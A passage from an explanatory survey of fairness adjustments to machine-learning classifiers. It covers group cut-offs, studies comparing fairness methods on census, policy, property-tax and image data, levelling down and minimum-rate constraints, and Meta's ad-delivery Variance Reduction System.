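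The researchers also proved that no method that equalises the chosen cost can produce fewer errors than random withholding if the original models cannot be improved and the scores must remain calibrated. Equalising a second, different cost as well would again require perfect predictions. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. They also doubted that people would accept having their records ignored at random in medicine or criminal justice.

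### Group thresholds in US lending

A US lender probably may not use cut-offs that differ by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in credit, and separate cut-offs would treat applicants with the same score differently because of their group. Lenders had some room to favour disadvantaged groups through special purpose credit programs, but a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule of April 22, 2026 bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples of the characteristics that the rule prohibits or restricts. The rule also ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group,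 so lenders have less legal reason to reduce such gaps. It set an effective date of July 21, 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautioned that courts may not agree with the Bureau's interpretation. Four of the five rules that Hardt and colleagues compared, including the maximum-profit rule, use an applicant's race and would face the same legal objection as separate cut-offs. The fifth is race-blind.

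## Census and public-policy data: how much accuracy fairness costs

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the cut-offs on a nearly ideal score gives nearly the best fair predictor of any kind. Real scores are not ideal, and hundreds of later papers proposed more elaborate methods that change the training data or algorithm to lose less accuracy. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared such methods with simple cut-offs by training and testing 11,000 models.

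Cruz and Hardt took most of their data from the 2018 American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau. They used it for five tasks: predicting income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, changes of address and employment. Each dataset had between 0.6 and 2.3 million people, and the protected attribute was race. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The eleventh evaluation task used 49,075 records from a medical survey to predict who would use health services at least ten times in a year.

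Each task used 1,000 trained models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. The learners were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Two of the five fairness methods alter the data before training, for example by removing correlations between the protected attribute and the other features. The other three build a fairness constraint into training. The 20 combinations include each learner without a fairness method, and they leave out some pairings because some fairness methods work with only some learners.

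### Unprocessing

Earlier comparisons had two common faults. A new method might start from a better underlying model than the post-processed one, so its advantage had nothing to do with fairness. Researchers also tended to make post-processing equalise error rates exactly while allowing competing methods to leave a gap, which usually permits higher accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt removed the first fault with a procedure they call *unprocessing*, which is roughly the reverse of post-processing. It recovers the unconstrained model hidden inside a fairness-constrained one:

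1. Take any trained model, including one trained with a fairness method, and keep its scores.
2. For each group, choose the cut-off that minimises errors, ignoring fairness.
3. Do this for all 1,000 models and select the one with the highest accuracy on validation data.
4. Post-process the selected model's scores for every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, from zero up to the gap it has without a constraint.
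5. On new test data, compare these versions with the 1,000 original models, matching each model with the version that has a similar gap.

Suppose that model M is 80% accurate with a 30-point gap, and that model N, trained with a fairness constraint, is 77% accurate with a 10-point gap. M is more accurate, but N has the smaller gap. If unprocessing raises N's accuracy to 79%, M is still more accurate. Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that post-processing M to a 10-point gap would then leave it at least 77% accurate, the accuracy N had at that gap.

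Unprocessing barely changes a model trained without a fairness constraint, because such training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group, and with calibrated scores the same cut-off minimises the loss in every group. Models trained with a fairness constraint changed much more. After unprocessing, they had about the same high accuracy and wide gaps between groups as the ordinary models, which suggests that the constraint had mostly moved the cut-offs rather than changed the quality of the scores.

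### Equalized odds within a slack

Removing the second fault required a way to post-process for approximate equality. Under exact equalized odds, all groups share one pair of error rates, so there are only two unknowns. With a slack r, each group s has its own false-positive rate fₛ and true-positive rate tₛ, and the rates of any two groups may differ by up to r. Let nₛ and mₛ be the shares of the whole population who belong to group s and have a negative or a positive outcome, and let c₀ and c₁ be the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The problem is to minimise

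Σₛ [c₀ nₛ fₛ + c₁ mₛ (1 − tₛ)]

subject to

- |fₐ − f_b| ≤ r and |tₐ − t_b| ≤ r for every pair of groups a and b, and
- (fₛ, tₛ) lying in the region between group s's ROC curve and the diagonal.

Curves computed from a finite dataset are made up of straight segments, so every condition is a linear inequality and the problem is a linear program. With four groups, the program has eight unknowns, and a standard solver usually finishes in seconds.

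The earlier lender with a yes/no model and two groups of 100 applicants shows what slack is worth. Solving the linear program for several values of r gives these results, from exact equalized odds to the unmodified model:

| Slack r | Group A: true-positive rate | Group A: false-positive rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 71% |
| 4 points | 64% | 16% | 73% |
| 10 points | 70% | 17.5% | 74.5% |
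| 20 points | 80% | 20% | 77% |

Group B's rates stay at 60% and 20% throughout. Each of the first four points of slack raises accuracy by half a point, and each point after that raises it by a quarter of a point. These rates are the Lagrange multiplier. The first four points raise accuracy more because they remove the need to approve randomly chosen group A applicants whom the model would reject. Cruz and Hardt show a similar case with scores instead of yes/no predictions, in which five points of slack make all randomisation unnecessary.

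### What the 11,000 models showed

On all 11 tasks, the most accurate model, once its cut-offs were adjusted, matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. In the five census tasks with four groups, this model always used gradient boosting. It was an ordinary model in two of those tasks and came from a fairness method in the other three. Where a fairness method produced the most accurate model, it helped by making the scores more accurate, and group cut-offs could then set the balance between fairness and accuracy.

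Methods that alter the data before training gave poor trade-offs. The best competitors were two methods that constrain training, one of which took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. A few models trained with fairness methods were more accurate on test data than any ordinary gradient-boosting model, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may be one reason.

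The number of groups also affected the results. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four racial groups but only 16 with two. On two other tasks with two groups, the gap was below one point before any attempt to reduce it, so a fairness method that does well on such tasks has little to correct.

The study covers equalized odds on tables of survey answers, not on images or text. The medical survey was much smaller than the census datasets and gave the widest confidence intervals, so the evidence for small datasets is weaker. Group cut-offs require the operator to know each person's group when making a decision and to be allowed to use that information.

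### When the scores lack the necessary information

Cruz and Hardt found no exception among their models, but they cite theoretical exceptions from Woodworth and colleagues (2017), who constructed loss functions and predictors for which post-processing performs worse than the best fair model.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, a test result matches it for 90%, and their errors are independent. The most accurate yes/no model ignores the test, because group membership is more often right when the two disagree. The model's output therefore contains only the person's group, and adjusting it can satisfy equalized odds only by treating everybody alike, which gives 50% accuracy. A model that used only the test would satisfy equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

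A model that outputs probabilities avoids the problem, because its scores still reflect the test. People in one group receive a score of 99% or 68%, depending on their test result, and people in the other receive 32% or 1%. Cut-offs of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second then reproduce the test result exactly, with 90% accuracy. Cruz and Hardt think their result held because gradient boosting produces probabilities close to the true ones on tabular data. If a model gives only yes/no answers or poor probabilities, retraining may do better than post-processing.

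Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, train a model so that later adjustments will cost less. Their method is not a change to a finished model, since the training comes first, but it lets the operator choose the balance afterwards without retraining. It rests on a theorem about demographic parity. Let η be a person's probability of a positive outcome. Let κ(0) be the cut-off for their group that gives exact parity, and κ(δ) the cut-off when the rule permits a gap of δ. Then

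accuracy at gap δ = accuracy at exact parity + E[ |2η − 1| for people with η between κ(0) and κ(δ) ],

where everybody else counts as zero in the average. The formula adds up the decisions that change when the requirement loosens. If exact parity requires a cut-off of 0.35, the rule approves someone with η = 0.40 and is right 40% of the time. Once the cut-off rises past 0.40, the rule rejects that person and is right 60% of the time, a gain of 0.20, which equals |2 × 0.40 − 1|.

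When exact parity is relaxed, decisions change first for the people whose scores are nearest to the exact-parity cut-off, and these changes bring the largest gains in accuracy. If many scores lie close to that cut-off, a small relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train a network to transform the features so that scores between the exact-parity cut-off and 0.5 move towards the exact-parity cut-off. A second objective keeps the predictions accurate. After training, a binary search finds the cut-offs for any permitted parity gap.

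Sakata and Fukuchi tested their method on two sets of face photographs and two tabular datasets. They summarised each trade-off curve by its hypervolume, an area that grows as a method offers higher accuracy at smaller fairness gaps. On the CelebA photographs, their method scored 0.82, against 0.73 for group cut-offs on ordinarily trained networks. On the tabular Adult income dataset, the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, well within the variation between runs. The Adult result fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that ordinary scores are good enough on census data. The difference was larger on COMPAS, the other tabular dataset, at 0.82 against 0.76, but the results varied much more. One method that retrains the model for each setting had a higher hypervolume than theirs on COMPAS and on the second set of photographs. Sakata and Fukuchi have not yet extended their method to equalized odds or to more than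 two groups.

### Training a correction on top of the model

An operator can also leave the original model frozen and train a second model to correct its outputs. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, adapted a training method called adversarial debiasing for this purpose. In the original method, an adversary tries to guess each person's group from the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well while making the adversary fail. The researchers instead train a "fairness adjuster", which adds a correction g to each prediction ŷ of the frozen model. It minimises

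distance between ŷ + g and ŷ, plus λ × unfairness of ŷ + g.

The true outcomes y do not appear in this objective, so an operator can fit the adjuster on data that record people's groups but not what happened to them. Ignoring the outcomes might be expected to cost accuracy. For squared error, Eberhard and colleagues bounded the extra loss compared with training for accuracy and fairness together. If both approaches reach the same level of fairness and find their best solutions, the extra loss is at most

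2 Σ (ŷ − y)(g − g′),

where g′ is the difference between the jointly trained model's prediction and ŷ. The bound is close to zero if the original model's errors are unrelated to the difference between the two corrections. In linear regression with a convex fairness penalty, the two approaches give identical models. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the features, so measuring distance from the predictions instead of the outcomes changes the objective only by a constant.

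The experiments on three standard datasets agreed with the theory. The researchers tuned both methods until the groups received favourable predictions at about the same rate, a criterion they call equalized odds but which is demographic parity.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Original accuracy | With the adjuster | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Age | 70.6% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
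| Adult | Sex | 80.4% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| COMPAS | Race | 66.3% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

Accuracy fell most on the Adult dataset, where the original model predicted a high income for almost no women and so needed the most correction.

Average accuracy gives no information about how many individual decisions change. This matters if experts have already checked the old model, since each changed decision may need checking again. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, add a second budget:

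maximise accuracy, subject to fairness ≥ τ and share of changed decisions ≤ p.

Their algorithm, COMMOD, approximates this problem with penalty terms. It multiplies the original model's log-odds by a factor r, which it computes from the person's features. Log-odds are positive for a "yes" decision and negative for a "no", so a decision changes only if r is negative. Training penalises values of r far from 1. The factor is a linear function of a few combinations of features, so an expert can see what kinds of people the update affects. COMMOD does not need data on anyone's group at decision time, so it can be used where group cut-offs cannot.

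In one example on COMPAS, the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions rose from 0.60 to 0.78 and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. Only 8% of predictions changed, so about three-quarters of those must have been correct before. Eberhard and colleagues used a different original model and training set-up, so the two COMPAS results don't show which method loses less accuracy for the same gain in fairness. On COMPAS and a law-school dataset, COMMOD changed fewer decisions than three competing methods at similar accuracy and fairness. The advantage was small when the fairness requirement was weak, because every method then stayed close to the original model.

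Di Gennaro and colleagues also proved that a given number of changes raises the ratio of approval rates most if they are all extra approvals in the disadvantaged group or all extra rejections in the advantaged group. The lender with two groups of 100 could raise its ratio from 0.57 to 0.8 with 13 extra approvals in B or 16 extra rejections in A. When the advantaged group is small, each extra rejection lowers its approval rate more, so rejections can require fewer changes than approvals, and a cap on changed decisions does not prevent levelling down.

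### Several fairness criteria at once

The loss of accuracy also depends on how many fairness criteria the operator enforces. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* compares three models on the census income task with five groups: the original neural network, the network post-processed for one criterion, and the network modified by the paper's own method, which aims to keep four gaps between groups within 5 points. The fourth gap is in the share of positive predictions that are correct.

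| Criterion enforced | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | Gap in share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Demographic parity | 78% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 35 |
| Equalized odds | 78% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33 |
| All four | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Enforcing a single criterion lowered accuracy by about one point, but it made the reliability of positive predictions much less equal across groups. Enforcing all four lowered accuracy by ten points. An "oracle" that chose its adjustments using the test outcomes was no more accurate, so the loss came from imposing the requirements on these scores rather than from errors in estimating the cut-offs.

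The method first chooses a pair of error rates for each group and then adjusts the model's decisions to match them. The share of positive predictions that are correct is a ratio, so a requirement to equalise it does not fit directly into a linear program. The method solves this by fixing a common target q. With base rate p, true-positive rate t, false-positive rate f and a permitted gap δ, the upper limit for a group becomes

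tp ≤ (q + δ/2)(tp + f(1 − p)),

which is linear in t and f. The lower limit has the same form. The method solves one linear program for each of many values of q and keeps the best result.

A second experiment on the same data shows how much an unconstrained measure can worsen. The researchers allowed a gap of at most 10 points in each of three measures: the true-positive rate, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the share of negative predictions that are wrong. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. The gap in false-positive rates, which this experiment did not limit, grew from 9 to 57 points, and the gap in positive predictions doubled from 24 to 48.

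### Public programmes with a fixed number of places

Many public agencies use a model to decide whom to help first. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested fairness methods on four such problems. Three came from their own work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data.

| Problem | Places | Share who have the predicted outcome | Groups compared by |
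|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 | 43% | Median income |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to school grade |
| Help for school crowdfunding projects likely to miss their goal | 1,000 | 24% | Poverty level |

The agency ranks people, buildings or projects by risk and selects as many from the top as it has places for. Accuracy means precision, the share of those selected who have the predicted outcome. The researchers measured fairness by true-positive rates, because the main harm in an assistance programme is missing someone who needs help. The most accurate models had disparities of 30% to 100% in these rates.

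Group-specific cut-offs removed the disparities in all four problems without noticeably reducing precision. The researchers used one period's data to calculate how many places each group should receive, such as 75 and 25 out of 100, and then applied those numbers to a later period. Only one other approach worked consistently. It selected a separate model for each group and also used group-specific cut-offs. Removing the protected attribute from the data had inconsistent effects and made the mental-health model slightly less fair. Choosing a fairer model from those already trained generally reduced precision considerably.

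Equalising true-positive rates can reduce accuracy so little partly because, on a list of fixed length, the people added and removed are all near the cut-off and may have similar risks. Suppose an agency has to replace 50 of the 500 people on its list. If the people it adds are 4 percentage points less likely to need help than those it removes, the list reaches two fewer people in need and precision falls by 0.4 percentage points. The loss would be larger if the groups' risks near the cut-off were far apart, or if the agency had to equalise false-positive rates too.

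### Property taxes

In the policy problems, improving fairness reduced accuracy only slightly, and in some settings the same change can improve both. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied American property taxes, which counties charge in proportion to their estimate of each home's value. An assessor who knows little about a house tends to put its value too close to the local average. The estimate is too high for cheap houses and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap houses pay a larger share of their home's value in tax, which economists call a regressive tax.

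The researchers had records of 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They measured accuracy by the average percentage difference between assessed value and sale price. One of their fairness measures was the price-related differential, which divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. If a county assesses a $100,000 house at $110,000 and a $300,000 house at $270,000, the ratios are 1.10 and 0.90, and their average is 1.00. The ratio of the totals is 380/400, or 0.95, so the differential is 1.05. Values between 0.98 and 1.03 meet professional standards. By another measure, 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

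In the first experiment, the researchers built two models for each county, one using three facts about each property and the other using all available facts. In the second, they tested whether counties could improve on their current assessments. One model predicted the sale price from the county's existing assessment and the sale date, and the other also used census data about the neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment. The researchers left out states that limit how fast assessments may rise.

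| Added information | Counties | Fairness and accuracy both changed significantly | Both improved | One improved and the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts about the property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

Smith and colleagues reported the size of the census gains for ten counties drawn at random from those with significant changes. The average error fell by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points, with a median of about 2.4. The price-related differential fell by 0.003 to 0.050 in nine of the ten counties and rose slightly in Queens, New York. Houses that sell may differ from those that don't, so the researchers repeated the analysis with weights to correct for this. The fall in error remained statistically significant in seven of the ten counties.

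Better accuracy does not guarantee a fairer tax. Assessments are less regressive when they rise more closely in step with prices, which the researchers measure by the covariance between the logarithms of the two. If models 1 and 2 have the same average prediction, then

covariance₂ − covariance₁ = ½ [(variance₂ − variance₁) + (squared error₁ − squared error₂)],

where variance refers to the spread of the predictions. A more accurate model makes the second bracket positive. The tax can still become more regressive if the predictions also bunch together enough to outweigh it. Added data usually had the opposite effect, lowering the estimates for cheap houses and raising them for expensive ones.

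Appeals against property tax assessments mainly correct those that are too high, and owners of expensive homes appeal more often. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by sale price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals can therefore make assessments more accurate on average while making the tax more regressive.

The gains in these experiments came from new information, which changing cut-offs cannot supply. A county could still apply the census model on top of its present system, since the existing assessment is one of the model's inputs. It also helped that a perfectly accurate assessment would be perfectly fair by this definition, which is not true of demographic parity when base rates differ, and that current practice leaves plenty of room for improvement. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation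 models, which usually outperform the alternatives. Smith and colleagues warn that a trade-off may appear in counties that already assess about as well as their data allow.

### Accuracy measured against biased records

All of these studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, and the records may be biased. A fairness adjustment can then appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in each of two groups are qualified for a job, but past evaluators recorded all 40 in group A as qualified and only 30 in group B. A model that reproduces the records has a measured accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 95%. If it also approves the ten people whom the evaluators overlooked, approval rates become equal, measured accuracy falls to 95%, and true accuracy rises to 100%.

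The result depends on which ten people the adjustment adds. If it picks them at random from the 70 rejected in group B, it will find only one or two of those overlooked. True accuracy then falls from 95% to about 91%, a loss of 3.6 points compared with the measured loss of 5. The argument that the adjustment helps therefore requires evidence that the records are wrong in a particular direction, and a score that still ranks the overlooked people above others who were rightly rejected. This argument is weak where the outcome is reliably observed.

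COMPAS is a doubtful case, and Cruz and Hardt left it out of their experiments because other researchers had found measurement bias in the data. Property prices are another doubtful case. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for as much as 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicts those prices accurately also reproduces the discount. The researchers still argue that assessments should move closer to sale prices, because Black residents already pay an estimated 10% more property tax for the same public services, and lower assessments would reduce that burden. The discount would remain, so owners would still get less when they sell.

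## Image classifiers and housing advertisements: whether equality helps the worse-off group

The gap between two groups can narrow without helping the worse-off group. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find cancers in scans. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. The model finds 90 of the cancers in group A and 70 in group B. The hospital then moves group A to an older scanner with blurrier pictures, and the model finds only 70 of group A's cancers, with as many false alarms as before. The gap in true-positive rates has closed from 20 percentage points to zero, so equal opportunity now holds. But 20 more people in group A have an undetected cancer, and nobody in group B is better off.

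This is a pure case of levelling down. Equal opportunity would also hold if both groups used the old scanner and the model found only 50 cancers in each.

### Face photographs

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) checked whether fairness methods for image classifiers help the worse-served group or achieve equality only by lowering performance. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and trained networks to recognise 13 attributes such as glasses, a smile or grey hair. The two groups were people labelled male in the dataset and everyone else. The researchers compared each of seven existing fairness methods with an ordinary network of the same kind. These methods act mainly during training rather than changing a finished model.

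The table gives averages over the 13 attributes, before and after each method. Each "lower" figure is for whichever group had the lower rate.

| Method | Lower accuracy | Lower true-positive rate | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving some training examples more weight | 89.5% → 89.1% | 57% → 60% | 15 → 8 |
| Predicting group and attribute together | 89.5% → 89.4% | 57% → 55% | 15 → 15 |
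| Separate classifiers on shared features | 89.5% → 88.9% | 57% → 66% | 15 → 10 |
| Removing group information with an adversary | 89.5% → 88.1% | 57% → 41% | 15 → 19 |
| Adding synthetic images | 90.1% → 89.9% | 61% → 61% | 13 → 9 |
| Penalty on the gap | 90.1% → 87.9% | 61% → 52% | 13 → 4 |
| Blending images from both groups | 91.4% → 86.4% | 73% → 44% | 8 → 4 |

All seven methods lowered accuracy for the group with the lower accuracy, and six lowered it for both groups. The penalty method narrowed the gap in true-positive rates by nine points, but both rates fell, the lower from 61% to 52% and the higher from 74% to 56%. Two methods raised the lower true-positive rate, so they helped by the measure that equal opportunity uses. For every model, the researchers reported results from the point in training at which the lower accuracy was highest, so a poorly chosen stopping point doesn't explain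 the losses. Differences as small as a tenth of a point may still be due to chance.

### Why image models differ from models of tabular data

Zietlow and colleagues explain the result by splitting each group's error on new data into three parts. *Noise* (N) comes from the labels themselves, since two people with identical answers on a census form may have different incomes. *Bias* (B) is systematic error that remains whichever training examples the model happens to receive, for example because the model is too simple. *Variance* (V) is error that depends on the particular training examples, and it appears when the model meets new data. The expected gap between groups A and B is then

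|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

For small models of tabular data, noise and bias are usually much larger than variance. Both appear as errors on the training data, so a method that equalises errors there will roughly equalise them for new people too.

A large image network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, which makes the bias close to zero. Most image datasets keep only one label per picture, so the labels can't disagree and the noise term is also zero. The gap in error between the two groups is then about |V_A − V_B|, the difference in their variances, which doesn't show up in the training data. If the network labels every training image correctly, both groups have a training error of zero, so a fairness constraint on those images already holds. The same network might still be wrong about 6% of new images in one group and 10% in the other.

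A fairness method can narrow the gap between groups on new images by making the network worse, because a classifier that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that a fairness penalty may in effect add noise to the training updates, and that unsuitable synthetic images may do similar damage.

This explanation does not apply when an operator sets group cut-offs on held-out data, because the operator can then see the errors on new cases. Such cut-offs can level down for a different reason, as equalized odds did when it brought every group down to the level of the group for which the credit score worked worst.

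If variance causes the gap, more varied data for the worse-served group should help. Zietlow and colleagues tested this with a network that can turn photographs into points in an abstract space and points back into photographs. They took a training photograph and three similar ones with the same label, picked a random point between their four points, and turned it into a new face with that label. In the adaptive version, they repeatedly measured each group's accuracy on held-out images and generated new faces for the group with the lowest accuracy.

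With two groups, the lower of the two groups' accuracies rose from 90.1% to 90.4%. But the gap in true-positive rates widened from 13 to 14 points, and the lower true-positive rate fell by between one and two points, so the benefit depends on the measure. The gain was much larger when the researchers defined four groups, by sex and by whether the person had the attribute. Accuracy in the worst-served of the four rose from 62% to 68%, and the gap in true-positive rates between the sexes fell from 22 to 12 points. These improvements came with a drop in overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

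The researchers recommend judging a model by its error rate on the worst-served group rather than by the difference between groups. They prefer accuracy to the true-positive rate for this purpose because a classifier can reach a true-positive rate of 100% by labeling every input positive.

### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace levelling down to the way researchers define fairness. Most fairness methods search for the most accurate model that has equal rates across groups. They may raise the lower rate, reduce the higher one, or do some of each, and all of these count as equally fair under this definition. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because equality becomes the only aim besides accuracy without anyone having argued that it should be. Russell is also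 an author of the image study, so the two papers are not independent.

They object to losses for one group that bring no gain to another. For example, finding fewer cancers in group A does not help the model find any in group B. By contrast, an agency that can do only 500 housing inspections has to remove one building from its list to add another, so one group's loss makes the other's gain possible.

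They give four reasons to reject levelling down of this kind:

- It needlessly harms people wherever good performance matters in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, adds to stigma and weakens solidarity between groups.
- It fails the purpose of equality law and of fairness research, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged people.
- It conflicts with many theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that require everyone to have enough.

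Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor under each group's rate instead of a limit on the difference:

minimise errors, subject to true-positive rate ≥ m in every group.

The hospital can compare the two kinds of constraint by moving its cut-offs while keeping the good scanner. Suppose the current cut-offs minimize errors in each group, and raising or lowering a group's true-positive rate by x points adds x²/50 errors.

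| Rule | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Change in false alarms | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal rates | 80 | 80 | +4 | +4 |
| At least 80% in each group | 90 | 80 | +12 | +2 |
| At least 90% in each group | 90 | 90 | +28 | +8 |

Requiring equal rates helps group B as much as setting a floor of 80%. But the equality constraint also makes the hospital miss ten more cancers in group A, and it adds twice as many errors as the floor. Finding 90 cancers in each group would also satisfy the equality constraint, but that option adds eight errors instead of four, so a search for the fewest errors would not select it.

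With a floor of 80%, each group has its own Lagrange multiplier. Group A is already above the floor, so its multiplier is zero and its cut-off doesn't change. Group B's multiplier is 0.4 errors per point, so finding one more cancer in B would add about 1.4 false alarms. With a floor of 90%, it would add about 1.8.

The same change simplifies the rule for lending under equal opportunity. In the earlier example, with a break-even probability of 0.82 and a multiplier of 0.03, the cut-offs were about 0.75 for the group with the lower true-positive rate and 0.89 for the other. A floor that produces the same multiplier keeps the first cut-off at 0.75 but lowers the second to the break-even probability of 0.82. The lender then no longer rejects profitable applicants in the second group to narrow the gap in true-positive rates.

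Somebody still has to choose the floor, and a low one may change nothing. A floor also doesn't limit inequality above it, so group A's rate could rise to 99% while B's stayed at 80%. An operator who finds that gap unacceptable can impose both a floor and a gap budget. The objective must also count false alarms, or the hospital could meet any floor by flagging every patient.

### The case for equality in itself

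An egalitarian can agree that nobody gains from the older scanner and still hold that the result is better in one respect. On this view, it is bad in itself that some people fare worse than others through no fault of their own. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whose book *Inequality* Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, has defended a position of this kind. Holding it doesn't commit anyone to using the older scanner, because a pluralist egalitarian also values welfare and can judge that 20 missed cancers matter far more than the closed gap.

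Equality may also benefit people in ways that error rates don't measure. If a model screens applicants for the same few jobs, qualified applicants in group B compete with those it recognises in group A, so recognising fewer in A can improve B's chances. If a public service works reliably only for some racial groups, offering it anyway may mark the others as second-class users. Withdrawing it until it works for everyone deprives its present users of the service but gives the provider a reason to improve it. Hardt and colleagues similarly argued that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions, because lenders bear the cost of poor ones.

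These replies are strongest where people compete or where unequal treatment affects their standing, and weakest in cases like cancer screening. They also depend on what happens after the model's decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that practitioners can rarely justify levelling down, partly because fairness researchers do not measure or report what a justification would require.

### How Meta adjusts housing advertisements

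Meta, the owner of Facebook, has applied a fairness adjustment to advertising on a very large scale. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over its delivery of housing advertisements, in what the Justice Department called its first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to predict which users would find an advertisement relevant, so the people who saw it could differ by race and sex from the audience the advertiser had selected. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case.

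The system works on the automatic auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the auction and later test the system's effects. Each advertisement competes on its total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Meta usually chooses the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by another number. Suppose an apartment advertisement has a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, and it loses to a rival with 0.08. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.25, the total value rises to 0.085 and the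 advertisement wins.

A second model, which Meta trained on past data, raises or lowers the bid. It receives the latest measurement of the gap for that advertisement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's own race or sex. The system changes the auction result without changing the predicted action rate, so it is a kind of post-processing.

Meta's 2023 paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, reports a two-week live test of two versions of a system that adjusts bids, one that could only raise them and one that could also lower them. Both reduced the gaps, and the second appeared to reduce them more, because a lower bid lets a rival advertisement win. But lowering a bid narrows the gap by showing the advertisement less often to the over-served group. The other group benefits only if the money saved buys more showings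 for that group.

### The targets and Meta's results

Meta calls the gap "variance", although it is not the statistical quantity of that name. The calculation starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who meets the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each user counts in proportion to the number of advertisements they saw in that time. The variance is

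½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

summed over the groups. Suppose that the eligible shares are 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and that the showings divide 30%, 15%, 47% and 8%. The variance is half of 10 + 0 + 8 + 2, or 10%. A tenth of the showings would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience.

Users report their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas and adds random noise to protect privacy. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's compliance, used artificial data to test the effect of the noise. In its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%. The share of advertisements with a variance of 5% or less fell from 54% to 33%, so the targets became harder to meet in that test.

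The targets require a minimum share of housing advertisements, not all of them, to keep their variance within 5% or 10%. This minimum share rose in stages during 2023. The results in the table cover advertisements with more than 1,000 showings and come from the 2023 report and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance limit | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
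|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

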